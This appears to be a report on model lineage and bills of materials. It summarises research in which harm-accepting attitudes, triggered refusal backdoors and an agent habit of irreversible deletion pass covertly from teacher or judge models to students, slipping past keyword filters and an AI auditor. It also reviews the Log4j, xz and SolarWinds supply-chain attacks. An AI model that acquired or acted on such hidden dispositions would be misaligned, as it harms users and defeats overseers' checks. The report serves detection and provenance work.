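In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a teacher's readiness to accept harm to people could pass to a student model through correct answers to science questions. This is a more realistic case than passing on a harmless liking for cats through random numbers, which nobody uses to train commercial models.

Tang and Yen made two teacher models from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by training both on the same 22 short scenarios, each ending in a decision. One learned to continue with the choice that accepted harm, and the other with the choice that avoided it. They then tested both on ManagerBench, where a model must choose between advancing its assigned goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of the ManagerBench scenarios, and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. Their scores on a general knowledge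 benchmark were nearly identical, at 74.0% and 74.5%, and neither differed significantly from the original model in how often it complied with openly harmful requests. A builder who checked only skills and refusals would therefore have missed the difference between them.

The teachers and the original Qwen3-32B then answered science, technology and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, so that each student learned from the same questions and only from correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

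The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. All three improved on held-out questions, the purpose of distillation, but they also moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. The Qwen student avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 27.7 percentage points. For Granite the gap was 23.5 points. The two teachers differed by 31.4 points, so most of that difference had passed to models with different weights. Ministral showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

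The students of the harm-avoiding teacher became safer, but they also became more reluctant to act in control scenarios where only property was at risk. They had learned to give caution more weight relative to completing the task.

### Where the attitude was hidden

To find what passed on the attitude, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same partial answer and compared their most likely next tokens. These differed at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training narrowed the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points in the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 in Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not narrow the gap appreciably in either student.

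A small fraction of the text therefore carried a large share of the attitude, but not all of it. The method is also hard to use in practice because it requires two versions of the teacher with opposite attitudes, and a company that buys answers from a commercial chatbot has only one.

Rewriting the answers did not remove the attitude either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers still avoided harm more often than the one trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers. The rewriters also influenced the students. Training on answers from the original Qwen3-32B made the Qwen student 14.5 points less harm-avoiding if Ministral had rewritten them, and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding if Granite had. A model that only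 cleans up the wording of a dataset can therefore influence the models trained on it, and belongs in their lineage.

Teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B produced much weaker results. Ministral kept the expected order with smaller differences, the Qwen student followed it only in part, and Granite showed little difference between teachers. The two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points on ManagerBench, almost as much as the Qwen teachers did, so it seems unlikely that the results were weaker because the teachers were more alike. Tang and Yen did not establish the cause. The students also did not differ consistently in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

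Tang and Yen built their teachers to be as different as possible in one respect, and two ordinary commercial models might differ less. They also trained the students as adapters, which may have strengthened the effect. Even so, this is the most relevant experiment so far for someone who trains on a chatbot's answers, because it used correct answers to normal questions, and the teachers and students came from different model families.

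### What later safety training removed

A builder might hope to correct an inherited attitude afterwards. Tang and Yen tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The pairs came from a general safety dataset. Harm avoidance on ManagerBench rose in every student:

| Student | Teacher | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
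| Qwen2.5-7B | Original Qwen3-32B | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original Qwen3-32B | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

The difference between the two teachers' students shrank from about 17 points to 7 in Granite, but only from about 15 to 13 in Qwen. The harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student was still less cautious after safety training than the other Qwen student had been before it.

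The same training cut that Qwen student's compliance with harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 20.5% to 4.0%, slightly below the 7.0% of the student with the original teacher. Someone comparing only their refusals would wrongly conclude that the first student was more cautious about harming people.

Supervised fine-tuning on prompts from the same safety dataset backfired. All four students then avoided harm in fewer than 8% of scenarios and complied with at least 60% of harmful requests. So a builder who adds safety training should measure whether it helped.

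### Sampled text and token probabilities

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) found that whether a student model picks up a teacher's hidden behaviour can depend on whether it is trained on the teacher's text or its token probabilities.

Researchers trained teacher models to refuse every request that contained a particular trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests with the trigger. Student models from the same model families then learned from the teachers' responses to 3,000 general questions or to number prompts. Some students imitated the sampled text, and others matched the teachers' token probabilities. None of the students' training data was designed to demonstrate the hidden refusals.

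Students trained on text sampled from the teacher refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, no more than untrained models did. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused about 20% on average, but the rate varied widely between models and triggers. The difference was largest for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, which refused 1.5% of triggered requests after learning from the teacher's text and 85.5% after learning from the same teacher's probabilities on the same questions.

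A likely reason is that the behaviour rarely affects a normal answer. If the trigger never comes up, the teacher's text looks like any other model's, and a student trained only on that text has little to learn the behaviour from. The teacher's probabilities also show how likely it was to produce other words.

More general properties passed either way. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on benchmark questions, and the students' scores usually rose, even when the students trained only on numbers. The teacher's benchmark training explains only part of some of these gains. On a hard science benchmark, the smallest Qwen student gained 3.5 points when trained on numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher and 2.0 points when trained on numbers from a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark, a difference of 1.5 points. On an easier science test, the difference was 8.9 points.

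Most of these figures come from a single training run, and other experiments could give different results. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues whose title reports that subliminal learning can transfer triggered behaviour. Treating sampled text as a safe channel would be unwise.

Teachers also pass on attitudes to harm through probabilities. In another experiment by Tang and Yen, the students wrote all the text themselves, and the teacher supplied only probabilities for what they had written. Granite avoided harm in 33.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 42.5% with the harm-avoiding one. The Qwen student had a similar gap of 7.4 points.

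A provenance record therefore has to name the channel as well as the teacher. "Distilled from model X" would describe both the Gemma student that refused 1.5% of triggered requests and the one that refused 85.5%. Recording the channel is particularly important for open-weight teachers, because anyone who runs one can read all its token probabilities, while commercial services usually return text and at most a few probabilities.

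### Judges that only give scores

A judge has even less room to influence a student, since it contributes only a score or a preference. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a liking for an animal could pass through that narrow channel. The student, a Qwen 2.5 model with no special prompt, wrote five number sequences for each request. A judge built on the same model scored each sequence c:

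score(c) = log p(c | animal prompt) − log p(c | neutral prompt)

A sequence scores high when the animal prompt makes the judge more likely to write it. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring sequence as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then trained the student on the pairs. This training increased the student's preference for the animal, and training with the labels swapped reduced it. The effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas.

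An ordinary judge would not subtract the neutral score to isolate its own bias. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) dropped that step and used a common training method in which the student makes eight attempts at a task and learns to favour those that score above the rest. The student wrote invented words or numbers, and the judge's score was the probability it assigned to each attempt. Kim and Choi compared each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal.

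The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, animals, type of text and way of giving the judge its preference, and the preference passed to the student in 17. The effects were very small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of naming one animal over the other by about 7%, and the students' choices mostly stayed the same. But the cause is fairly clear, because the transfer disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

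The judges' preferences affected trivial details. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, a judge leaned towards larger or smaller values depending on the animal, and largely kept the same lean when told to hate that animal. When the judge came from another model family, it favoured different strings, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. They also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these dispositions appeared in the students' answers.

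These results are at most suggestive for Harvey's legal model Tenet, because its judge followed a detailed marking scheme, which none of these experiments tested. The judge's base model is still worth recording, since reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept some of their base models' preferences.

A model can also influence a student by selecting its training examples, even if it neither wrote them nor scored them during training. In logit-linear selection, a teacher with a biased system prompt selects the pairs from an existing preference dataset for which the prompt most increases its preference for the chosen answer. The pairs look unrelated to the prompt, but according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), students trained on them acquire the bias, including students built on different models. A builder who uses a model to filter a dataset should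 therefore list that model in the provenance record too.

### Agents that learned from safe tasks

AI agents carry out tasks by calling software tools. Companies often train a cheaper agent on trajectories, which are records of the steps a stronger agent took. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a habit of deleting things would pass from one agent to another through trajectories in which nothing was deleted.

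The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was trained on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response. It then produced 400 trajectories for safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports. A filter threw out every trajectory that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean". A second copy of Llama was then trained on the rest.

The researchers gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete, archive or flag something for review. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama. In a simulated environment that executed its commands, 33.9% of its attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible alternatives for the same 150 tasks, helped show that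 the habit itself was responsible, not just the training format.

Results varied widely between runs. The three students whose average was 35.5% chose destruction first in 8.8% to 59.8% of trials. On average, students also exceeded their baselines when the teacher was a different size or, in one set-up, when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, a related habit of granting everyone full access to files appeared in 7.7% of cases, compared with none at baseline.

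Neither the filter nor an AI auditor that read the trajectories one by one prevented transfer. But the amount of data the filter discarded could have warned a builder. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 trajectories in the three runs with the deletion-prone teacher, and at least 397 in the control runs. If deletion keeps appearing in a teacher's trajectories for harmless tasks, that teacher is worth a closer look, so the share of data that a filter discards is easy and useful to record.

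### The channels compared

| Channel | What passed | Conditions | What researchers did not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences written by a teacher | A liking for an animal | Strongest with a shared base model and a low-rank adapter; full fine-tuning needed far more data | Strong, reliable transfer between different base models |
| Correct science answers | Readiness to accept or avoid harm | Qwen teachers; students from three model families, trained as adapters | Consistent transfer from Mistral teachers; a consistent change in refusals |
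| Sampled text from a teacher | Some benchmark knowledge, from teachers trained on benchmark questions | Same model family, mostly single runs | Hidden refusals, from teachers trained to refuse when a trigger appears |
| Token probabilities | Hidden refusals, up to 85.5%; attitudes to harm | Hidden refusals: same model family, with large differences between triggers | Equally strong transfer in every model |
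| A judge's labels or scores | Small shifts in animal preference; some rude, harsh or persuasive habits | Judge and student usually shared a base model | Transfer from judges of another family |
| Preference pairs that a model selected | The bias in the selecting model's prompt | Worked with different student models | Any visible link between the pairs and the bias |
| Agent trajectories from safe tasks | A habit of choosing destructive actions | Mostly Llama models; large differences between runs | Protection from keyword filters or an AI auditor |

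## What software bills of materials record and what incidents taught

A finished model may carry no visible trace of the teacher and judge models that influenced it, so builders know about them only if someone recorded them. Makers of ordinary software have a similar problem. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, cite estimates that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components, and many of those components contain others. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components. When someone reports a flaw in one, users can search the list to see whether their software contains it.

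### The fields

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies published the current list of fields on 29 July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Eight of the 17 fields describe each component, and nine describe the SBOM itself.

The first component fields are the producer (whoever created the component), name and version. The identifier is a standard label that a program can use to look up the component in a database of known flaws. A hash is a short string computed from the component's file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, so a recipient can check that a file is exactly the one listed. The dependency relationship links two components when one is "necessary for the operation of the other". The remaining two fields give the hash algorithm and the licence.

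An SBOM records its own author, who need not be the component's producer, and the time of its latest change. The author also signs it digitally so that recipients can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

Suppose a company sells insurers a program called ClaimsDesk, which uses Log4j, a free library for keeping logs. The main fields for Log4j might look like this:

```
Component:     Apache Software Foundation, Log4j Core, version 2.14.1
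Identifier:    pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1
Hash:          SHA-256, value unknown
Relationship:  ClaimsDesk 4.2 depends on Log4j Core 2.14.1
SBOM author:   Example Software Ltd, 2026-11-30T09:00:00Z
```

The SBOM's author wrote "unknown" for the hash because it did not have the component's file. CISA asks authors who leave out required information to state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. A buyer then knows whether to press the supplier for the information or look for it elsewhere.

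### What changed from the 2021 list

The first US list was the Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which had only seven fields. The main changes since then are:

| Subject | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of a component | Supplier, which some people took to mean the distributor | Producer |
| Hash and licence | Recommended extras | Minimum fields |
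| Depth | At least the top-level components | All components, including components of components |
| Missing information | Mark where the list of dependencies may be incomplete | For every field, distinguish unknown from withheld |
| How the author made the SBOM | Stage of development recommended | Stage, tool and tool version |
| Signature | Encouraged | Minimum field |
| Errors | Recipients should tolerate occasional mistakes | Recipients can expect accurate data, and authors should correct errors promptly |

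NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that drafted the first list, included a hash in its proposal, but the final document only recommended one. The department explained that some tools never have access to the original file, and that packaging the same component in different ways produces different hashes.

The 2026 list covers AI software but adds no fields specific to models.

### Log4Shell: finding a component

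In 2013, Log4j's volunteer developers accepted a feature that let the library look up data on other computers while it wrote a log entry. An attacker who got a program to log specially written text could make the program fetch and run code from the attacker's server. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported this flaw, now known as Log4Shell, to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021. The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fixed version, 2.15.0, the next day.

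Installing the fix was often easier than finding out where it was needed. Thousands of software packages contained Log4j, sometimes several layers down, and many owners didn't know it was there. Apache couldn't warn them because it had no "customer list". CISA set up a public list of affected products on 13 December, with help from researchers and vendors, while attackers were already scanning the internet for vulnerable systems. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

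An accurate SBOM for each program would have let its owner search for Log4j by name, even if a supplier's supplier had added it. It would not have revealed the flaw earlier, since version 2.14.1 looked harmless until December. The version number in the SBOM would also have been useful, because researchers soon found more flaws and Apache released three further versions to fix them.

Log4j was also a separate part, so owners could replace it without rebuilding everything around it. Some owners could not upgrade immediately, so they deleted the single file that contained the vulnerable code.

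### The xz backdoor: a trusted upstream turns hostile

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. One unpaid volunteer maintained it for years. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same attacker or group, pressed the maintainer to work faster and accept help. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) found in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that Jia Tan was approving changes alone by December 2022. In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that let anyone holding a particular secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

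The attacker hid most of the malicious code in the project's public repository, disguised as test files for the compression software. The script that extracted this code and built it into the library existed only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source code that Linux distributions download. Anyone who read the repository would have seen some odd test files but nothing that used them.

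Developers often add build files to a release by hand, so a mismatch between the repository and the release did not look suspicious in itself. In a preliminary check of about 61 Debian packages that popular server software relies on, Lins and colleagues found that only ten used an archive the hosting platform had generated automatically from the repository. They could not determine where the code for nine of the packages came from.

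Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was the first person outside the attack known to have recognised the backdoor, which he found while investigating slow logins on a test system. Freund (2024) reported in the announcement *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, dated 29 March 2024, that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library installed and 0.3 seconds without it. Most distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions, or had them only in pre-release systems.

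Before that announcement, an SBOM would have shown nothing wrong. The producer and version were genuine, the hash would have matched the official file, and the release archives were signed. A signature shows that the key's holder approved a file, and in this case the holder was the attacker.

After the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered, an SBOM would have helped system owners find the affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. But the SBOM's contents would have depended on when it was made. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely, which does not use the xz library. Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with libsystemd, which does use it. An SBOM made from OpenSSH's original source code would have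 missed this connection, while a complete one made from Debian's finished build would have included it.

Stronger defences would have controlled how the release was made. With a reproducible build, a second party can produce an identical program from the same source. Lins and colleagues point out that this does not help if both parties start from the same compromised archive, so they recommend tying each release to a specific, public version of the source. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the stages of a build so that the stage that compiles a program cannot use its test files. That would have kept this backdoor out of the library.

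### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a compromised build

In the SolarWinds attack, the software producer was honest but had lost control of its build system. Many US government agencies used the company's Orion software to monitor their computer networks. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The attackers installed a program on a server where SolarWinds built Orion. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the program waited for the server to start compiling Orion and then replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor. SolarWinds found that the attackers had practised inserting code in October 2019 and had put the backdoor into releases from March to June 2020. They never changed the company's source code repository, so a review of the stored code would not have revealed the backdoor.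 According to Microsoft, the attackers probably inserted the malicious code before the final stages of the build, when SolarWinds signed the finished file, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

The attack went unnoticed for months. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised, according to GAO. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them.

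An SBOM would have been even less informative in the SolarWinds case than in the xz case. The backdoor was inside one of SolarWinds' own files, so an SBOM would not have listed it separately. The file's hash would have matched what customers received, because the file was already compromised when SolarWinds released it. Once the attack was public, customers could have used an SBOM to check whether they had an affected version, though most presumably already knew they had bought the software.

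SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

### Whether SBOMs work in practice

The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find Log4j, although Log4Shell should have been an ideal case for them. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation for the people receiving SBOMs. Timing may partly explain the finding, since the Commerce Department had published its first list of minimum SBOM elements only five months before Log4Shell was disclosed. The finding is still a warning that a company can have an inventory it cannot use in an emergency.

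CISA now says that better tools have "significantly improved SBOM data quality", but its document gives no measurements to support this. The document also treats methods for checking accuracy and completeness as out of scope, though it suggests that recipients use other tools to look for unlisted components.

CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed, but that conclusion is only safe if the list is complete. Under the more cautious 2021 document, recipients were to assume that dependency data were incomplete unless the author stated otherwise. The older rule suits models better. For example, Thinking Machines Lab named only one of Inkling's teachers, so readers can't rule out other models as teachers.

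Two SBOM tools can also produce different lists for the same program even if both work correctly. A tool that reads the source code lists the components the developer requested, but the build may include slightly different versions. A tool that examines only the finished program has to infer its components. The 2026 fields that record the tool and the stage of development help a recipient interpret such differences, but they don't show which list is right.

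SBOMs can also miss copied code, because a developer who pastes code from another project creates a dependency with no package name or version for a tool to detect. CISA advises the SBOM author to record the copied code as if it were a separate component. This works only if the developer remembers copying it and tells the author. Training a student model on a chatbot's answers raises much the same difficulty.

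### What carries over to models

The basic fields work well for models. A weights file has a producer, a name and usually a version, and its hash identifies the exact file that someone tested. A dependency graph is just as useful. In the earlier insurer example, a lineage record would connect a problem in the large company's base model to the start-up's fine-tune and the hobbyist's 4-bit copy. Without that record, the large company, like Apache, would have no reliable way to find the people affected.

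Hashes are much less useful for showing that two models are related. Fine-tuning or quantising a model changes its hash completely, even if nearly all of its behaviour stays the same. A hash can confirm that a builder started from a particular file only if someone recorded that file's hash at the time.

The lesson of SolarWinds applies only partly to AI models. Merging and simple forms of quantisation involve no training, so another party with the same inputs, software and settings can often repeat the step and compare hashes. A large training run is too expensive to repeat as a routine check, and small differences in hardware and the order of calculations usually produce different weights anyway. Many developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders have no equivalent of the xz repository to compare the release against.

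#### Components that cannot be removed

The owner of a fine-tuned model can't replace its base model the way the owner of a program can replace Log4j, because the base model and the fine-tuning are combined in the same weights. If the base model's developer releases an improved version, the builder normally has to repeat the fine-tuning on it and test the result again. A separately published adapter is a partial exception, since its owner can remove it to recover the original base model. But the adapter was trained for one set of weights and may work badly on a new version.

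Removing a disposition by further training differs from deleting a faulty file because the training may impair other abilities or leave related behaviour in place. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 may have made the model somewhat less accurate, and the uncensored Qwen build stopped refusing but kept some of the political views that had accompanied its refusals.

#### Influence without inclusion

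CISA's definition of a dependency does not cover teacher and judge models. A student model still runs after its teacher has been deleted, so the teacher is not necessary for its operation. Under a strict reading, Inkling's SBOM would leave out Kimi K2.5, and Tenet's SBOM would leave out the Kimi model that marked Tenet's answers.

The 2021 document mentions another relationship, "derivation" or "descendancy", for a component that resembles a known one but contains changes. This describes a fine-tune or a quantised copy reasonably well, but it describes a student model poorly, because a student may have a different architecture from its teacher and share only some of its behaviour.

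A student model "was shaped by" its teacher, but the strength of that relationship can vary widely. Tang and Yen's Granite students, for example, picked up much of their Qwen teachers' attitudes to harm but little from Mistral teachers. A lineage that used the same arrow for both cases would be correct, but a builder couldn't use it to tell them apart. The arrows show which upstream models to investigate, but the builder still has to test the student.

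#### Fixes without a version number

A security researcher can often show that a software flaw is gone by checking that an attack that used to work now fails. Apache could therefore announce which flaw each new version of Log4j fixed, even though other flaws remained. Software makers can also tell customers whether a known flaw affects a particular product by issuing a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement.

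A disposition seldom has such a clear end point, because it occurs at some rate and developers have to decide how low that rate should be. That decision can also depend on how the model is used. R1 suppressed political answers but not translations, so a translation company and a news service could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same file.

A fix in one file does not necessarily extend to copies of it. Rager and colleagues tested an 8-bit copy of R1 1776 that refused political topics the full-precision file did not refuse, although both files had the same producer, name and release. An SBOM with a separate entry and hash for each file would have distinguished them, but only testing each file could have shown that the suppression had returned.

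## What AI bills of materials record and how the record is lost

CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI software may need elements that an ordinary software bill of materials lacks. An AI bill of materials adds entries for models, datasets and how developers made them.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have agreed on a list of such elements, though following it is voluntary. France's agency, ANSSI, announced the list on 13 May 2026 in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, which describes it as a guide to what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI.

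### The G7 list

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts 50 elements into seven clusters, in addition to the general SBOM fields.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: author, date, signature, tools and relationships between components |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole product: its parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, description and training |
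| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational metrics |

Upstream models belong mainly under "Model description", an element for a model's capabilities, known limitations and lineage. The working group's examples of lineage include "models used for distillation or finetuning", so a developer can name a teacher model there as well as a base model. This improves on the general SBOM, whose definition of a dependency excludes teachers. But the element also covers intended uses, weaknesses and software libraries, so a developer could omit the lineage without leaving the element empty. The group doesn't prescribe a format for lineage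 or any of the other contents.

The metadata cluster offers a more structured alternative, the "SBOM dependency relationship", which can record that one component includes another or is "largely derived" from it. Like the derivation relationship in the 2021 document, it describes a fine-tune better than a student model.

Judges have no element of their own. The "Model training properties" element covers pretraining and post-training, usually through a link to other documentation, and its examples are names of methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Harvey could fill in this element for Tenet by writing "reinforcement learning", without mentioning the judge.

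Synthetic data appears only under "Dataset provenance", where the group suggests recording "the methods used to create it". An entry might name the exact model and prompts or say only "generated by a language model". A separate element lists the software used to create, modify and maintain a dataset, such as labelling and filtering tools. A generous reading of that element would include a model that paraphrased a teacher model's answers or selected preference pairs.

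None of the 50 elements is for values or behavioural tendencies. The security metrics cover matters such as resistance to manipulation, and the operational metrics cover uptime, delays and the time taken to resolve incidents. A developer could list a tendency as a known limitation, but only after noticing it and deciding that it was a limitation. For example, a developer who thought a model's political framing was correct would have no reason to list it.

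This gap is understandable, since cybersecurity agencies wrote the list to help people track vulnerabilities. The group also considered an element for how autonomously a system makes decisions. It recognised that autonomy is relevant to security but left the element out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including safety requirements.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list covers what to record but not which file format to use. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have extensions for AI. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, develops CycloneDX. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

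OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, explains how to describe a model in the CycloneDX format. An author records the base model under `pedigree.ancestors`. In the guide's example, the record for a small Llama model adapted by the company Unsloth lists Meta's original as the ancestor. An ancestor can have its own bill of materials, so a reader can follow the links upstream until they reach a model without one.

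The guide's list of ways to derive a model includes fine-tuning, quantisation, format conversion, pruning (removing less important weights) and adapters, but not distillation. A developer could still list a teacher model as an ancestor, but readers would probably assume that the student contained the teacher's weights. A training method can be labelled `rlhf` (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but there is no field for the judge.

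For test results, CycloneDX has a structured field called `performanceMetrics`. Each entry can give the type of test, the value, the subset of the data and a confidence interval. The guide says that the format currently supports metrics for performance benchmarks, but a builder could use the same fields for behaviour. For example, CAISI's finding on how often Kimi K2 Thinking went along with Chinese Communist Party talking points might look like this:

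```
"performanceMetrics": [
  { "type": "Agreement with CCP talking points",
    "value": "26%", "slice": "Chinese prompts" },
  { "type": "Agreement with CCP talking points",
    "value": "7%",  "slice": "English prompts" }
]
```

A program could search and compare these entries, provided that they also linked to the prompts and scoring rules.

A structured field can also contain nonsense. The guide's example gives a Qwen model a score of 58.2 on a general knowledge benchmark, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which doesn't contain the score. The interval seems to come from confusing the conventional 95% confidence level with the result. A shorter example, OWASP CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, uses the same fields correctly for a speech model with a word error rate of 3.2% and an interval from 3.0% to 3.5%.

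CycloneDX also has free-text fields for ethical considerations and fairness, which come closer to values. An ethical consideration has a name and a way to reduce the risk. A fairness assessment describes a group at risk, the benefits and harms to that group, and a remedy. The guide's example describes a model that wrongly labelled some people as untrustworthy but gives no rate, so a builder could not tell whether a fine-tuned version was better or worse.

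The next version may be more useful for agents. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces separate records for what an agent may do and what it has been seen to do. Each finding would include its method, evidence, date and the name of whoever made it, so one document could hold conflicting findings from a supplier and an independent tester. The announcement describes an agent's actions, tools and permissions, but doesn't mention political framing or attitudes to harm.

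Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how the open-source community behind SPDX developed its AI extension. In SPDX 3.0, an author can record that a model descends from another model (`descendantOf`) and that it was trained on a dataset (`trainedOn`). A free-text field holds other information about training, and a `metric` field holds names and values for measures of prediction quality. An author could name a teacher or judge model in the free text, but software would have trouble finding it there.

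Two research designs rely less on a developer's description of a model. The Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) attaches signed statements to datasets, models and software and carries them through the chain of dependencies. The AI Risk Scanning framework (AIRS) runs checks on a model, including hash checks and probes for backdoors, and stores the results as evidence. Both focus on integrity and security, so a model could pass their checks and still have an inherited political slant.

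### What Hugging Face pages contain

Most people who download an open-weight model see its Hugging Face page before any formal bill of materials. The page's model card has a short block of metadata that software can read and a longer description for people. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues used both to trace how models descend from one another. The `base_model` field identifies a parent, and a tag such as `base_model:finetune:org/repo` adds the type of derivation. The metadata can also hold a test's task, dataset, metric and result, as in sample code from Ultralytics, which makes computer-vision software.

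The written description can include anything, and may be the only place where a developer names a teacher, though Inkling's card names none.

| Format | Base | Teacher | Judge | Behavioural test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX 1.7 | `pedigree.ancestors` | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Possible in fields for performance tests | Value, subset and confidence interval |
| SPDX 3.0 | `descendantOf` | Free text | Free text | Possible in a field for prediction quality | Name and value |
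| Hugging Face metadata | `base_model` and type of derivation | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Possible as a task, dataset and metric | Value |
| Model card text | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |

All three structured formats record the base model well and could store a behavioural score with some improvisation, but they record the teacher and judge models poorly.

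### How quickly licence terms disappear

Even a well-designed field helps only if each new developer fills it in. Xu and colleagues tested how well information about ethical-use restrictions survives, using 2,142,823 public model repositories collected from Hugging Face in October 2025. These restrictions are licence terms that forbid uses such as surveillance, malware or election interference.

The researchers first identified which models were related. They took parents from the metadata, then searched card text and repository names for more, which produced 1,033,781 links between models. When they checked 417 repositories against GPT-5's reading of the same pages, 94.2% of the links were correct and the method had found 93.8% of those that existed. However, it wrongly assigned a parent to about three in ten of the models that had none. A second program classified the licences and agreed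 with carefully checked labels on 94.5% of a sample of 200.

The audit then started from 1,916 restricted models that had no parents. These models had 133,812 descendants within ten hops. The results therefore describe the descendants of restricted models, a small part of the two million repositories.

Restrictions disappeared quickly. The share of descendants that still showed one fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 1.31 hops:

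share remaining after h hops ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

On this fitted curve, about 59% of descendants still show a restriction after one hop, 35% after two and 20% after three. The fit is close (R² = 0.98), and the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed large losses. A restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a page, but a downstream developer can't see it there.

Merging adds a small further loss. A permissive licence appeared on 6.6% of merged models with both restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. The models in the two groups differed in age, so changing habits on the platform could explain part of the gap.

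### The four audit states

A restriction can be missing because a developer openly changed the licence or because nobody wrote anything down. Xu and colleagues sorted the descendants into four audit states to separate these cases.

Suppose that the large company's base model in the insurer's lineage has an OpenRAIL licence, which bans certain uses and requires derivatives to keep the bans. The start-up's fine-tune comes next, followed by the hobbyist's 4-bit file. The state of the 4-bit file depends on what the two of them wrote:

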